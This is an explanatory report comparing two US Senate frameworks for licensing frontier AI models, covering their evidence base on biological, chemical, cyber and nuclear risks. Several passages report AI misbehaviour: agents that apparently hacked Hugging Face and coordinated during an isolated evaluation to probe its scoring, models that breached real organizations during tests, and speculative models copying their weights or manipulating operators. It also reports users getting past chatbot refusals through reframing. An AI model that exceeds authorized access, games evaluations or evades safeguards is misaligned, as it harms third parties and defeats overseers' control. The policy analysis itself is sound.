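# The Blumenthal–Hawley and Romney–Reed–Moran–King Frameworks for Frontier AI, 2023 to 2024

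## What were the two Senate frameworks, and where did they come from?

In 2023 and 2024, two bipartisan groups of US senators published short outlines for federal regulation of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, published the one-page "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act" in September 2023. Four senators published the two-page "Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks" in April 2024: Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats.

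Both groups wanted developers to obtain a license from a federal oversight body, but their frameworks differed in scope. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted one law to cover consumer protection, lawsuits, children's safety and national security, with export controls to keep advanced models from China and Russia. Romney's group dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and asked developers to meet cybersecurity standards to prevent the theft or leak of models.

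### The models in question

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is stored as a very long list of numbers, called model weights. During training, computers repeatedly run text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs" (Federal Register, 2023). Training is expensive, but anyone who copies the finished weights can run and alter the model on their own machines without paying for it to be trained.

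A company can therefore keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send in questions, so that it can still refuse some requests or cut off a customer. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release (the senators mostly wrote "open source"), but it cannot recall them once other people have copies.

"Frontier model" means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the term covers different models each year, which is awkward for a law. Capability is also hard to measure and can be fully seen only after training, whereas a developer can estimate in advance roughly how many operations a training run will take. Lawmakers have therefore turned to training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The figure that recurs in this report is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A leading AI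 chip of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At that speed, one chip would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 10,000 chips would need nearly four months.

### A framework is not a bill

A framework describes what a law should contain. Congress cannot vote on it because it has no legal text, as a bill does. After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the committee responsible for the subject, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills stop there. If the committee approves the bill, the majority leader decides whether to bring it to the floor, where most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before a simple majority can pass them. The House must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Bills still unfinished when a two-year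 Congress ends expire.

Both frameworks were released during the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025). Democrats and their independent allies held 51 Senate seats, so an AI bill with their full support still needed nine Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, which made sponsors from both parties nearly essential.

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policy documents, wrongly labels the second framework as enacted. Its page for the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) gives April 16, 2024 as the date of both proposal and enactment. Four senators released the document that day, but neither chamber ever voted on it. AGORA correctly lists the earlier *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) as proposed on September 7, 2023 and not enacted.

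### The 2023 hearings and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its ranking member, the senior senator of the minority party. On May 16, 2023, Blumenthal opened what he called the first in a series of hearings "intended to write the rules of AI" by playing a recording that imitated his voice. Software had cloned the voice from his floor speeches and ChatGPT had written the words, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He then called for AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access, and be liable when their products cause harm. He argued that Congress had failed to act on social media and should not repeat the mistake.

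That day, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told the senators that government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities". Christina Montgomery of IBM urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, asked for a safety evaluation before wide release, similar to a clinical trial. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework combines Altman's approach with Montgomery's. It covers powerful general-purpose models, whatever people use them for, and also models in high-risk uses.

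On June 6, 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing its language model LLaMA. Meta had released the model to approved researchers, but the full version appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days, according to the letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2023). At a hearing on July 25, published in another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal proposed a licensing regime for companies in high-risk AI development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked Congress to secure the whole supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models on his own company's servers.

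The framework followed on September 8, a day after the date in the archive. Blumenthal called it a "milestone" and a "solid starting point" in his office's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), which also traces the document to the subcommittee's hearings. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington, reported that he told a Connecticut news outlet he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. He and Hawley held a hearing on the framework on September 12, with witnesses from Microsoft, the chip designer Nvidia and Boston University's law school. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023) notes that the hearing took place the day before the Senate's first AI forum. The detailed proposal did not appear by the end of the year, and the bill the two senators eventually wrote, S. 2938, dates from September 2025.

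The text that Senator Blumenthal's office published has five headings. The first would require companies to register with an independent oversight body and meet its licensing requirements if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" (the text's example is GPT-4) or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The second would let both that body and private citizens hold AI companies liable for harm, and would clarify that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI. The third would use export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries and gross violators of human rights. The fourth covers transparency: disclosures about training data and safety, notice to users that they are dealing with an AI, watermarks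 or similar markers on deepfakes, and a public database of incidents. The fifth would give people notice and a right to human review when AI makes consequential decisions about them, give them control over their personal data, and set strict limits on generative AI involving children. Blumenthal and Hawley did not define "sophisticated", set a compute threshold, or address the theft or leaking of models.

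### Executive Order 14110

Seven weeks later, on October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, acting before Congress did. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can rest only on powers the president already has under the Constitution or existing law. Biden based the order partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. He used that law to make AI developers report to the government.

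The duty applied to companies building or planning to build "dual-use foundation models". The order, as published in the Federal Register, describes these as broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples are making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Developers had to tell the government their training plans, who owned and possessed the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

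That definition depends on what a model can do, so a company can't be sure whether its next model will qualify. The administration therefore initially required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report, as did cloud companies when a foreign customer used their machines for the most advanced training runs. These requirements gave the government information, but they did not create a license that an agency could refuse.

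### The letter to the Senate AI working group

The four senators behind the second framework came to AI from defense and intelligence work. King co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to devise a cyber defense strategy and whose recommendations led to the post of National Cyber Director. He also chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on strategic forces, which oversees nuclear weapons. Reed chaired the full Armed Services Committee, and Moran sat on the Intelligence Committee. Romney was the senior Republican on the Homeland Security subcommittee on emerging threats, which held its own hearing on advanced technology and national security in September 2023. At a Senate hearing that month, he placed himself "in the camp of being more terrified about AI". Beal-Cvetko (2024) recalled the remark in *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk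 of artificial intelligence* when the framework came out.

The four senators released their framework on April 16, 2024, with a letter to the Senate's AI working group: Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The group had organized the AI forums of the previous autumn and was preparing a plan for legislation. Romney and his colleagues made a limited request, which *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), from Senator King's office, reproduces in full. They acknowledged disinformation, fraud, bias, threats to privacy and lost jobs, but left those to others. They wrote that any comprehensive plan should also guard against catastrophic risks from biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons.

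They also asked Congress to consider a "permanent framework". The letter does not explicitly argue against relying on Biden's order, but there were clear reasons not to. The senators cited testimony from the September 2023 hearing that the government might lack the authority to respond to such risks, and a president cannot create new legal authority by order. An order also does not bind the next president. Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His own order on advanced models, from June 2026, sets up a voluntary review before release but does not require licensing.

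Beal-Cvetko, reporting for the Utah news site KSL, wrote that the letter contained "few specifics". That is fair to the letter but less fair to the two-page framework that came with it, which used Biden's threshold as the basis for a licensing system. The framework would apply to future models that pass 10^26 operations and are either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would have to know and vet their customers. Developers would have to notify an oversight entity before training, build in safeguards against threats in those four fields, protect the model against theft and premature leaks, and obtain a license before release. How widely they could distribute the model would depend on its risk. The senators listed a new interagency body, the Department of Commerce, the Department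 of Energy and a new agency as options for the oversight entity, but did not choose one. They wanted the entity to report to Congress on new risks as the technology changed.

The senators presented the framework as a draft for discussion and invited comments until May 17, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, an announcement from Senator Reed's office. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, responded on the last day. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praises the senators for taking up extreme risks and asks them to address systems that people fail to control, as well as misuse. Biden's order had included that danger in its definition, but the Romney group had left it out.

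The comment period was badly timed for influencing the letter's recipients. The working group published its roadmap for AI policy on May 15 (Future of Life Institute, *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap*, 2024), two days before comments closed. Romney's group continued on its own and spent several months turning the framework into a bill, according to his statement from Senator Hassan's office. Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, joined the four as a sponsor. They introduced the bill, S. 5616, on December 19 (Center for AI Policy, *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2024), about two weeks before the 118th Congress ended.

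### Timeline, May 2023 to January 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley open their AI hearings; Altman suggests licensing |
| June 6, 2023 | The two senators write to Meta about the LLaMA leak |
| July 25, 2023 | Blumenthal outlines a licensing regime at a hearing |
| September 8, 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley announce their framework, dated the day before |
| September 12, 2023 | Their subcommittee holds a hearing on the framework |
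| September 13, 2023 | The Senate holds its first AI forum |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| April 16, 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran and King release their framework |
| May 15, 2024 | The Senate AI working group publishes its roadmap |
| May 17, 2024 | Comments on the Romney group's framework close |
| December 19, 2024 | The Romney group and Hassan introduce S. 5616 |
| January 3, 2025 | The 118th Congress ends, and S. 5616 dies with it |
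| January 20, 2025 | Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 |

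## What threats were they meant to meet, and how strong was the evidence?

National security was only one of Blumenthal and Hawley's five subjects. They wanted to keep advanced AI from China, Russia and other hostile or abusive governments, but did not explain what any of these governments might do with it. In the text that AGORA archives, the harms they described in detail were mostly domestic, and some had already begun: sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child abuse material and election interference. They also wanted the oversight body to monitor AI's effects on employment.

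Blumenthal and Hawley's framework does not mention biological weapons, although they had heard testimony about that threat six weeks before they published it. At their hearing on July 25, 2023, Amodei warned that AI could help otherwise unskilled people develop such weapons. He told the senators that some of the steps require knowledge "that can't be found on Google or in textbooks", according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

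Romney, Reed, Moran and King put such weapons among their four "extreme risks" and worried mainly about terrorists and hostile states. Senator King's office also named "less sophisticated bad actors" in its announcement. This is a different problem from the one Blumenthal and Hawley described. Export controls can keep a model from a foreign government, but they can't stop a terrorist in the United States from subscribing to an American chatbot.

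The four senators also worried about regulating too much. They wrote that American companies must keep their advantage over foreign adversaries, and that new rules must not shut out new entrants. Foreign rivals were therefore a reason both to regulate and to keep the rules light. This helps explain why the senators limited their framework to four risks and to models more powerful than any then in use.

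Romney feared more than his framework covered. At the September 2023 hearing on emerging threats, he spoke of "enormous risks to humanity at large", to national security and to jobs, according to the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023). In a June 2024 interview for Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), he complained that no American regulation yet restricted actions that could have "existential, or health, or other serious consequences".

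### Officials and witnesses

Blumenthal and Hawley cited no evidence in their one-page framework. The Romney group's letter, which the U.S. Senate (2024) published with the group's framework, has 28 footnotes, so readers can check only the Romney group's case.

Much of that case is official warnings. The senators listed the Departments of Defense and State, the intelligence community, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and senior officials from four other bodies. They reused the list in the findings of S. 5616, where the text published by the U.S. Congress adds radiological weapons to the original four kinds. The list shows that many parts of the government were worried, but it is weaker evidence of what AI models could do, because the sources are policy reviews, threat assessments, testimony and a speech. The commission published its report in 2021, before ChatGPT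 was released.

Rick Stevens, who directed computing research at the Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory, told the Senate energy committee on September 7, 2023, that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. The warning appears in a single cautionary paragraph in eight pages of testimony. *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (Stevens, 2023) mostly argues that the Department of Energy should build advanced AI for science and security, with an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Stevens was speaking about future tools and offered no data on existing ones. A group that builds a model in secret will also not apply for a license to release it, so only the framework's proposed reporting of large computing purchases might expose such a group.

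At the same hearing, David Turk, the deputy energy secretary, made the more common argument that AI "makes it easier for less sophisticated actors to do more sophisticated kinds of attacks", as quoted in Fox News' *Biden talks about the future of artificial intelligence*.

Jeff Alstott of the research organization RAND went further at the emerging-threats hearing on September 19, testifying that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks" that would cause pandemics. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) described no experiment and gave no figures to support this claim.

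Alstott's testimony still appears to have influenced the framework. He wanted oversight at three stages (hardware, training and release), and the framework has a heading for each. He proposed that operators of large computing clusters identify their customers, that developers protect models from theft, and that independent assessors examine models before release. He also suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, six weeks before Biden signed his executive order. The senators adopted versions of all these proposals. They left out the two aimed directly at biology, which would have required companies that synthesize genetic material to vet their customers and screen their orders. That omission is surprising if the main fear is a manufactured pandemic, because screening works whether or not the customer used AI.

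Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told that hearing that the American biological weapons program of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo got through many of the steps toward a biological weapon with a handful of scientists, though its biological attacks failed. Allen argued that biotechnology had become cheaper and simpler since then. That makes the threat more plausible, but his main example was gene editing, so his testimony leaves open how much an AI model would add.

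### The studies in the footnotes

The senators conceded that much of this information could at the time "be found online by a dedicated party", particularly one with expertise. They thought the risk became clearer when one tool gathered the knowledge and made it available to non-experts asking simple questions.

Given this concession, a study has to show "uplift", meaning how much more a person achieves with the model than the same person would achieve without it. A worrying answer from a chatbot is not enough, because a search engine may give the same one. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, which most of the studies in the letter lacked.

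In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for example, Soice, Rocha and colleagues divided non-scientist students and instructors into three groups of three or four (*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, 2023). Each group had an hour to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help someone cause a pandemic. The chatbots pointed them to viruses already discussed in the scientific literature and to published laboratory methods. Two groups got around occasional refusals with known tricks. The third presented its questions as concern about laboratory safety and met no refusals.

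From this, Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents "widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". An hour in a classroom is far too little evidence for that claim. Every group had chatbots, so the exercise could not show what the participants would have found with a search engine, and nobody attempted any laboratory work. The researchers called it "a qualitative classroom exercise" and acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process. They did show that the safeguards of early 2023 were easy to get around. They recommended outside testing of new models before release, which is close to what the senators proposed. They also recommended screening DNA orders, which the senators left out.

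The Carnegie Mellon reference is to a 2023 preprint by Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes, who built a system in which language models planned and ran chemistry experiments. The preprint demonstrated the system but did not compare people who had it with people who did not. The passage the senators quoted, about "substantial concerns" over dual use, is the researchers' judgment about where such systems might lead.

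The senators cited a written statement that Rocco Casagrande, executive chair of the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, gave to a Senate AI forum on December 6, 2023. The statement is expert opinion, not a published study with methods that other researchers can check.

Evidence for the other three risks was even thinner. On cyberattacks, the senators relied on a journal article, posts by two security companies, a report by the European police agency Europol, and warnings from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Their nuclear example was an article by Matt Korda, who had obtained instructions for a dirty bomb from a chatbot. Korda noted that the initial results contained information "broadly available online", though further questions produced more precise answers. A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, so it is a radiological weapon, which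 was not strictly one of the framework's four risks. S. 5616 added "radiological", which covers such weapons.

### RAND's missing results

The RAND citation matters most, because RAND ran the kind of comparison that the senators' concession called for. But the senators cited the wrong edition, a report from October 2023. In that report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) found that models could produce concerning text but left the practical effect to future research. RAND called it a "preliminary study" in its newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023). RAND published the results in January 2024, nearly three months before the senators sent their letter. Several of the letter's footnotes give February access dates for other sources, so the final report was available while the senators' staff were still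 checking references.

For that final report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, recruited 12 main teams of three researchers to play attackers. They wrote four scenarios and assigned three teams to each. Within each scenario, they randomly chose one team to use only the internet and gave the other two the internet plus one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with a limit of 80 hours per member. Four biologists and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

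The researchers combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scores 9 for operations and 1 for biology therefore gets 3 overall, where an ordinary average would give it 5. This makes sense for an attack that fails if either the biology or the operations fail.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a model averaged 3.30. The 0.22-point difference favored the teams without a model, but it was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64). None of the plans reached the "satisfactory" range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not assist with planning a biological attack.

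This result contradicts any claim that those models gave planners a large advantage. It also fits poorly with Alstott's testimony, though a model can be "capable of assisting" someone and still add little to a search engine. But the experiment was very small, with four teams working without a model and eight with one. The internet-only scores alone ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, so differences between teams could easily have hidden a modest effect. One model also refused many of the detailed questions, so the result applies partly to a model with working safeguards, which anyone who obtains the model's weights can remove.

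Mouton and colleagues added three teams to test whether background mattered. Two knew little about biology or language models, like the non-experts in the senators' letter, and they produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans despite having a model to help them. The third team had experience of getting around safeguards and produced the best plan, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its biological score to careful reading of academic papers. They also scored that plan less strictly, since only four experts judged it, without the discussion that had lowered the other scores.

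OpenAI ran a separate test in which people worked individually to find information for a biological scenario, and reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Walsh (2024) reviewed both studies in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* a month before the senators sent their letter. He pointed out that OpenAI had measured access to information, not the ability to make anything, and that critics disputed the statistical correction behind its conclusion. The senators cited neither OpenAI's test nor Walsh's review.

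Past attacks are another reason for caution about the biological case. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about one in 5,800, with an average of 0.25 deaths each. That record shows how hard such attacks have been, but it can't settle whether future models would make them easier, as the senators argued.

The evidence in April 2024 supported a weaker claim than the letter's tone suggests. Serious people inside and outside government expected the danger, and safeguards were poor, but the best experiment had found no measurable uplift from the models then available. This evidence can still justify a law, since the framework applied only to future models and a single pandemic could kill millions. The senators' case would have been more honest if they had cited RAND's final report and argued from its findings.

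### What researchers learned by 2026

Hong and colleagues published a much stronger test in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt biological laboratory work with either language models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. Of those with a model, 5.2 percent reached the main goal, compared with 6.6 percent of those without one. Unlike RAND's teams, the novices had to work at a laboratory bench, where written instructions are often not enough.

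The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could rule out a very large effect on the main goal but not a moderate one. If ten people had succeeded with a model and five without, a standard test would still not have found a significant difference. The results also don't cover the models of late 2026, because participants used models more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models has appeared.

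For newer models, the main evidence comes from the companies that make them. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Well-resourced groups already have trained people and equipment, whereas in their letter the senators were most concerned about non-experts typing simple prompts.

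The companies' findings on cyberattacks are more alarming. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its own risk framework. OpenAI gave only a small group access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

Developers can test current models with the safeguards switched off, which few outsiders can do. But they also set the thresholds, run the tests and decide whether a model has exceeded them, and they have products to sell. Their reports are good evidence that capabilities have risen sharply since 2024, but they do not show how often a real attacker would succeed. Tests without safeguards are also a better guide to what someone who stole the weights could do than to what a customer could do. Of the four risks, the cyber risk now has the strongest evidence, although the senators had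 offered little for it beyond official warnings and reports of criminal use. The claim about novices and biological weapons remains unproven.

### Models acting outside their developers' control

All of this evidence concerns people who misuse a model. MIRI (2024) asked the senators to add to their framework a danger that can arise even when the user is careful and well-intentioned. Developers do not fully understand what happens inside a model, so they cannot reliably predict how it will behave in new situations. If a capable model can also act by itself, for example by running programs or using the internet, its mistakes may do serious damage. MIRI's examples were a model that launches a cyberattack to get information or resources, one that copies its own weights to another computer, and one that manipulates the people operating it.

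Such behavior can begin during training or internal testing, before a release license would apply, so MIRI also asked for tests during development. It wanted security standards designed to prevent a model from escaping as well as being stolen. It admitted that testing is harder here than for misuse. To test for misuse, an evaluator can ask experts for the most dangerous tasks and see whether a person with the model can do them. To test for autonomy, the evaluator must discover everything the model might do.

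Three days later *Science* published a similar warning, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argued that developers train models with reward signals that only roughly capture what they want, so a model can learn to satisfy the signal without doing what the developers intended. They wrote that existing governance initiatives "barely address autonomous systems", but conceded that researchers did not agree on exactly how extreme risks arise. Two of the coauthors, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had testified alongside Amodei at the July 2023 hearing (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Blumenthal and Hawley did not name loss of control in their framework either, although their general requirement for testing before deployment could have covered it.

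The Romney group had also heard about the problem. Alstott's list of threats included "progressively more general intelligence", and Hassan said at the same hearing that she wanted AI that "cannot easily behave in unexpected ways". After Hassan joined the group as a sponsor of S. 5616, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the bill in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* as a safeguard against both "misuse and misalignment".

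The omission was easy to defend in 2024, when MIRI's real-world example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users in 2023 and done only minor harm. Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 made the omission much harder to defend.

OpenAI found that its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between July 11 and 13. It published an account in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated independently and reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cyber evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

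On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

These incidents closely match MIRI's letter. During testing, models attacked outside computers without authorization, in at least one case apparently to get information. No terrorist or hostile state was involved. The Romney group's rules on notice and safeguards might have helped, but the group designed its main check, the license, to stop a dangerous product from reaching the public, and here the damage came from the tests. Blumenthal and Hawley's requirement to report adverse incidents might at least have alerted the government to the breaches,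 but their text leaves unclear whether it covered accidents in testing.

MIRI's larger fear is of systems that surpass people at most intellectual work and permanently escape control. These events fell well short of that. The agents were taking part in hacking exercises, and human error had left some of the tests connected to real targets. OpenAI contained its agents after discovering what they had done. The events still show that a law against extreme cyber risks needs to cover what models do inside a developer's own laboratory, before anyone applies for a license.

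## Who would have needed a license, and on what conditions?

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to license companies, while the Romney group wanted to license each model before its release. A company license, like a bank charter, lets the holder stay in business as long as it keeps up certain practices. A model license is closer to drug approval, since the developer has to return to the government with every new product.

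| | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Romney group's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developing a "sophisticated" general-purpose model, or a model for high-risk uses | Developing a model with more than 10^26 training operations that is general-purpose or intended for one of four sensitive fields |
| What the license covers | The company | The model |
| Timing | Not stated | Notice before training, license before release |
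| Conditions | Registering information about models; programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting | Sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats |
| Who decides | A new independent oversight body | An interagency body, Commerce, Energy or a new agency |
| Enforcement | Audits, action by the oversight body and perhaps state attorneys general, private lawsuits | Refusing or restricting a license; no penalties named |

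### Registration or a license?

Blumenthal and Hawley never wrote that a company must hold a license, or what it may not do without one. They described their licensing regime in five sentences, which AGORA archives in full. In the first, they asked that companies "register with an independent oversight body" and did not mention a license. In the second, they listed "licensing requirements", including registering information about models. In the third, they gave the body power to audit "companies seeking licenses".

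An agency that keeps a register usually accepts anyone who files the right information, whereas a licensing agency can reject an applicant. Within days, two law firms read the passage differently. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) described a duty to register, while Crowell & Moring described a duty to register and "pursue a license".

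The senators almost certainly meant to require a license, not only registration. They headed the passage "Establish a Licensing Regime", and in the announcement from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2023), he listed "License requirements" first among the framework's principles. He also said that AI companies would have to apply for licensing, according to News 12's *Sens. Blumenthal, Hawley work on bill to protect public* (2023). Registration was probably the first step toward a license. Anyone turning the framework into a bill would still have had to decide whether an unlicensed company could train a model, use it internally or sell it.

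The trigger is just as loosely defined, with GPT-4 as the only example of a "sophisticated" model and facial recognition as the only example of "high-risk situations". The second category also depends on how customers use a model. If a small company wrote image-matching software for sorting holiday photographs and a police force bought it to identify suspects, the senators' wording would require the company to register, because its model would now be "used in high-risk situations". The framework's separate rules on notice and human review would not clearly apply to the police force, because the senators wrote them for companies.

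The four conditions would require a company to maintain programs for managing risks, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. Blumenthal and Hawley set no standard that a model must pass. A company could run thorough tests, find a serious danger, release the model anyway and arguably still be "maintaining" a testing program. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, saw a similar gap and responded that licensing a company would first require definitions of safety, responsibility and the harms that companies should prevent.

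Lawsuits would have supplied some of the missing pressure. If a company's model breached someone's privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognized harm, both the oversight body and the victim could sue the company. Congress would also consider giving state attorneys general "concurrent enforcement authority", so a state could act when the federal body did not. But these remedies mostly work after the harm is done, and they suit a fake explicit image better than a pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage a pandemic causes.

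### The Romney group's three stages

The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework divided its rules by stage, beginning with hardware. Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing power for AI would have had to report large purchases or heavy use to the oversight entity, and to identify and vet their customers, particularly foreign ones.

The senators suggested borrowing the threshold for these reports from Biden's executive order, which covered large computing clusters as well as models, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes. The order's initial threshold for a cluster was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second in a single data center with very fast networking. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. A cluster a tenth as fast would fall below the threshold but could still do the same work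 in about four months at peak speed, or longer in practice. Unless the senators chose a lower threshold, a developer willing to wait could therefore have trained a frontier model on a cluster too small to report.

Hardware reports would still have helped to check developers, because a company that hid a training run would also have needed its supplier not to report it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a cloud provider can verify how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data. They support customer checks at this scale partly because only a few providers would have to do them.

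At the second stage, developers would have to notify the oversight entity before they began training, build in safeguards against the four risks, and meet cybersecurity standards. The text published by the U.S. Senate makes these duties mandatory but says only that developers "could be required" to report how they had fulfilled them. Without such reports, the entity would know little more than that a powerful model was in training. The text also does not mention any power to stop the training.

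The license would come at the third stage, before release, so a developer that used a model only inside its own company would not need one. The evaluation would "only consider" whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks, so the entity could not refuse a license on the grounds that a model was biased, infringed copyright or threatened jobs. Blumenthal and Hawley put no such limit on their oversight body.

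The Romney group did not define "sufficient" or say clearly who would do the testing. Developers would "undergo evaluation", which could mean tests by government scientists or a government review of the developers' own results. MIRI asked the senators to require external audits, by the oversight body or another organization, so that AI companies would not be "grading their own homework". That was a sensible request, because the companies know far more about their models than the government does.

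### How widely could a developer share a model?

The license would also determine who could use the model. A low-risk model could be licensed for open-source release, and a riskier one only for "vetted customers or limited public use". A vetted customer might be a drug company whose identity and purpose the developer had checked, and limited public use might mean a chatbot that blocks certain subjects. The senators offered these levels as examples and did not define the boundaries between them.

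These tiers let the entity do more than approve or ban a model, but they also expose a weakness in the senators' test. Developers commonly train a finished model further (fine-tuning) so that it refuses dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training quickly and cheaply. MIRI therefore advised the senators to treat an open model as if it had no such training. An evaluator can ask whether the safeguards on a chatbot hosted on the developer's own servers would stop a terrorist, but for an open model the evaluator has to ask what the terrorist could do after removing them. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the second, so the license for open release would have to depend on the model's underlying abilities, even though the framework calls for evaluating safeguards.

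A mistake in the most permissive tier would also be permanent, because nobody can recall published weights. For a hosted model, the entity could in principle narrow the license later, but the senators did not mention suspending or revoking licenses.

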